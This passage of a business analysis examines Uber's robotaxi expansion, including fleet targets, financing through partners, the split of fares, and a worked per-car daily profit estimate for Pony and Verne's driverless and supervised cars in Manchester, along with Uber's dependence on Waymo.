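S&P Global reported in April that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, about 50 times the November figure. The difference is probably due to a misunderstanding rather than a large cut in Uber's plans. When Uber and Nvidia announced the 100,000 figure in October 2025, they said the fleet would start growing towards that number in 2027.

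Uber's later plans are still very large. In August Balaji Krishnamurthy, its chief financial officer, spoke of commitments for about 120,000 vehicles over the next few years. Khosrowshahi expected cars using Nvidia's technology in 28 cities by 2028. Uber expects to have 2,000 cars at the end of 2027, so it would have to add them much faster after that to meet these plans.

### Who pays for the cars

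Uber would rather not own most of the robotaxis it offers. Its ordinary business needs little capital because drivers bring their own cars, which is part of why investors like it. Szumski thinks the best way for Uber to offer robotaxis is through "asset-light" partnerships, in which somebody else owns the fleet. Uber has that arrangement with Verne in Zagreb, but it owns its cars in London.

Krishnamurthy said Uber was investing about $10 billion in autonomous vehicles over several years. Some of the money buys shares in companies that develop driving software, with payments tied to progress. For each dollar Uber has put in, those companies have raised $2.50 from other investors. The rest of Uber's money helps establish fleets, for example by paying for depots or guaranteeing orders to carmakers.

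If Uber had to buy all the cars itself, they would use up most of the $10 billion. Khosrowshahi said the Lucid could cost $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 each, 120,000 cars would cost $9 billion, leaving $1 billion for the software companies and the depots. Krishnamurthy said Uber was talking to outside investors about sharing the cost, so funds may own some of the fleets and lease the cars to operators.

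Uber can afford much of this. In the third quarter its revenue rose 10% to $14.8 billion, and it had $2.54 billion of free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment in the business. But it is also buying the food delivery company Delivery Hero and aims to spend about half of its free cash flow on buying back shares.

The carmakers are another risk. An analyst on the August call asked whether Lucid, which had a new chief executive and was cutting costs, could deliver the cars it had promised. Khosrowshahi pointed to Lucid's backing from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which also owns a stake in Uber. That backing makes Lucid less likely to run out of money, but doesn't ensure it will build the cars on time.

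### How the fare is shared, and what a Pony car costs

Uber and its partners have not published how they divide fares. If a partner owns the car, Uber can keep a share of each fare and pass on the rest, much as it does with drivers. If Uber owns the car, it keeps the fare and pays the developer for the software. In Manchester, fares have to provide income for Uber, Pony and Verne, and perhaps for a separate investor that owns the cars.

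Khosrowshahi hopes competition among developers will get Uber good commercial terms. Pony would get better terms from Uber if few other systems were ready for British roads.

Pony does not appear to have published what it charges partners for a car either. The 70% saving it announced in 2025 was for the parts of its driving kit, and partners also have to pay for the car itself. Lucid's price of about £53,000 to £60,000 is a rough guide, though a Pony car may well be cheaper because the Arcfox is a mass-produced Chinese model and the Lucid is a luxury one.

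Pony says its cars break even in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, meaning that an average car's income covers its charging, maintenance, insurance, remote assistance and a daily share of the purchase price. When Pony first announced this for Guangzhou, in November 2025, it told investors that each car there was completing about 23 orders and bringing in 299 yuan (about £32) a day.

That is only about £1.40 an order, so costs in Guangzhou must be very low. Wages, electricity and insurance cost more in Manchester, but so do taxi rides. Pony's claim is therefore good evidence that a busy driverless car can pay for itself in a cheap city, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in Britain.

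### A day's income from one car in Manchester

The example below shows what a driverless car in Manchester might earn and cost. The car makes 25 paid trips in 16 hours, at an average fare of £10 before tax. Khosrowshahi said in August that robotaxis on Uber's app often made somewhere from the mid-20s to the low 30s in trips a day, so 25 is at the lower end. Uber keeps 20% of the fare. The car costs £50,000 and lasts five years, and one remote assistant, who costs £18 an hour, watches ten cars. The costs of charging, cleaning, repairs and insurance are guesses.

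The last column replaces the remote assistant with safety drivers on the minimum wage for adults, £12.71 an hour.

| Per car per day | Driverless | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | £250 | £250 |
| Uber's share | −£50 | −£50 |
| Cost of the car | −£27 | −£27 |
| Charging | −£14 | −£14 |
| Cleaning, repairs and depot | −£35 | −£35 |
| Insurance | −£20 | −£20 |
| Remote assistant | −£29 | None |
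| Safety drivers | None | −£203 |
| **Left over** | **£75** | **−£99** |

The driverless car makes £75 a day for Pony and Verne to split, while the supervised one loses £99. The real loss would probably be larger, because people with private hire licences and special training are likely to earn more than the minimum wage, and employers must also pay national insurance and holiday pay.

The supervised car could not realistically make enough trips to break even. Each trip brings in £8 after Uber's share, so the car would need 38 trips a day, or one every 25 minutes for 16 hours, including the drive to each pick-up. That is more than Uber reports even for its busy robotaxis.

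The loss is tolerable while a fleet is small. Fifteen cars would lose about £540,000 a year, a modest price for gathering evidence about the software and getting customers used to the cars. A fleet of 2,000 cars would lose about £72 million a year. Supervised service therefore makes sense only as a step towards driverless service.

The driverless surplus is fragile too. The car needs about 16 trips a day to cover its costs, and with six, the upper estimate for Zagreb, it would lose £77. A fleet company would probably also have to charge VAT, unlike most self-employed drivers outside London, who earn too little. If the £10 fare included VAT at 20%, the surplus would fall from £75 to about £42.

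A surplus of £75 a day per car would not make Pony profitable either. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $68.7 million, or roughly £207 million a year at that rate. Even if Pony kept the whole surplus instead of sharing it with Verne, it would need about 7,500 more cars like this one to cover that loss.

### Whether developers need Uber

Some doubt that the best developers will keep sharing their fares with Uber. Szumski notes that Waymo has increasingly entered new American cities alone. He thinks that if this continues, Uber is more likely to have to finance cars itself and carry the cost on its own books.

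Uber depends on Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, two of its nine live cities and two of the three that are clearly driverless. When an analyst asked about press reports on the relationship, Khosrowshahi called Waymo a very important partner and said he believed the companies would continue together there in 2027, but he did not say they had agreed to. If Waymo left, Uber would lose both cities unless other developers' cars replaced Waymo's.

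Khosrowshahi's main answer is that Uber will have many other suppliers. He compares self-driving software with AI models, where people once expected a single winner but several strong competitors emerged. The comparison is reasonable as a forecast of how many companies will develop good systems, but replacing a robotaxi supplier is much harder than switching AI models because the new supplier needs permits, depots and cars in each city. Khosrowshahi accepts that robotaxis have to enter markets one at a time, and argues that this is why developers need Uber's help.

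The number of trips per car is better evidence for Uber. A developer that can fill its cars from the first day has less reason to spend money on its own app. However, the figure comes from Uber and covers small fleets. The app can find plenty of suitable trips for a few dozen cars in a large city. Thousands of cars would have to take less convenient trips too, and might wait longer between them.

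Robotaxis are also still a tiny part of Uber's business. At 30 trips a day each, 700 cars would make about 147,000 trips a week. Uber's 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, including deliveries, average about 315 million a week, so the robotaxis would make roughly one in 2,100 of them. Even 2,000 cars would make only one in 750.

Khosrowshahi gave a higher figure in August, saying that autonomous vehicles made "hundreds of thousands" of trips a week, less than 0.5% of Uber's volume. A fleet of 700 would need to average more than 40 trips per vehicle per day to reach even 200,000 a week. He may have been describing the whole industry or counting deliveries by pavement robots.

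He treats the small share as a reason for patience. He said that adoption will be slower than it has been for AI search, partly because of regulation, and that this gives Uber time to develop other partners. Uber would indeed lose little revenue today if every robotaxi left its app, but the delay also gives Waymo time to build its own customer base in the cities that matter most to Uber.

Szumski reports that Uber is short of drivers in some countries, partly because of high fuel prices. He thinks that if the shortages last, Uber may have to bring in robotaxis sooner than it would like and earn less from each of them.

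Uber is in a stronger position with Pony and Verne in Manchester than it is against Waymo in America, because neither partner has established customers in Manchester. The risk for Uber is that Waymo launches in Manchester with its own app while Pony's cars still need safety drivers.
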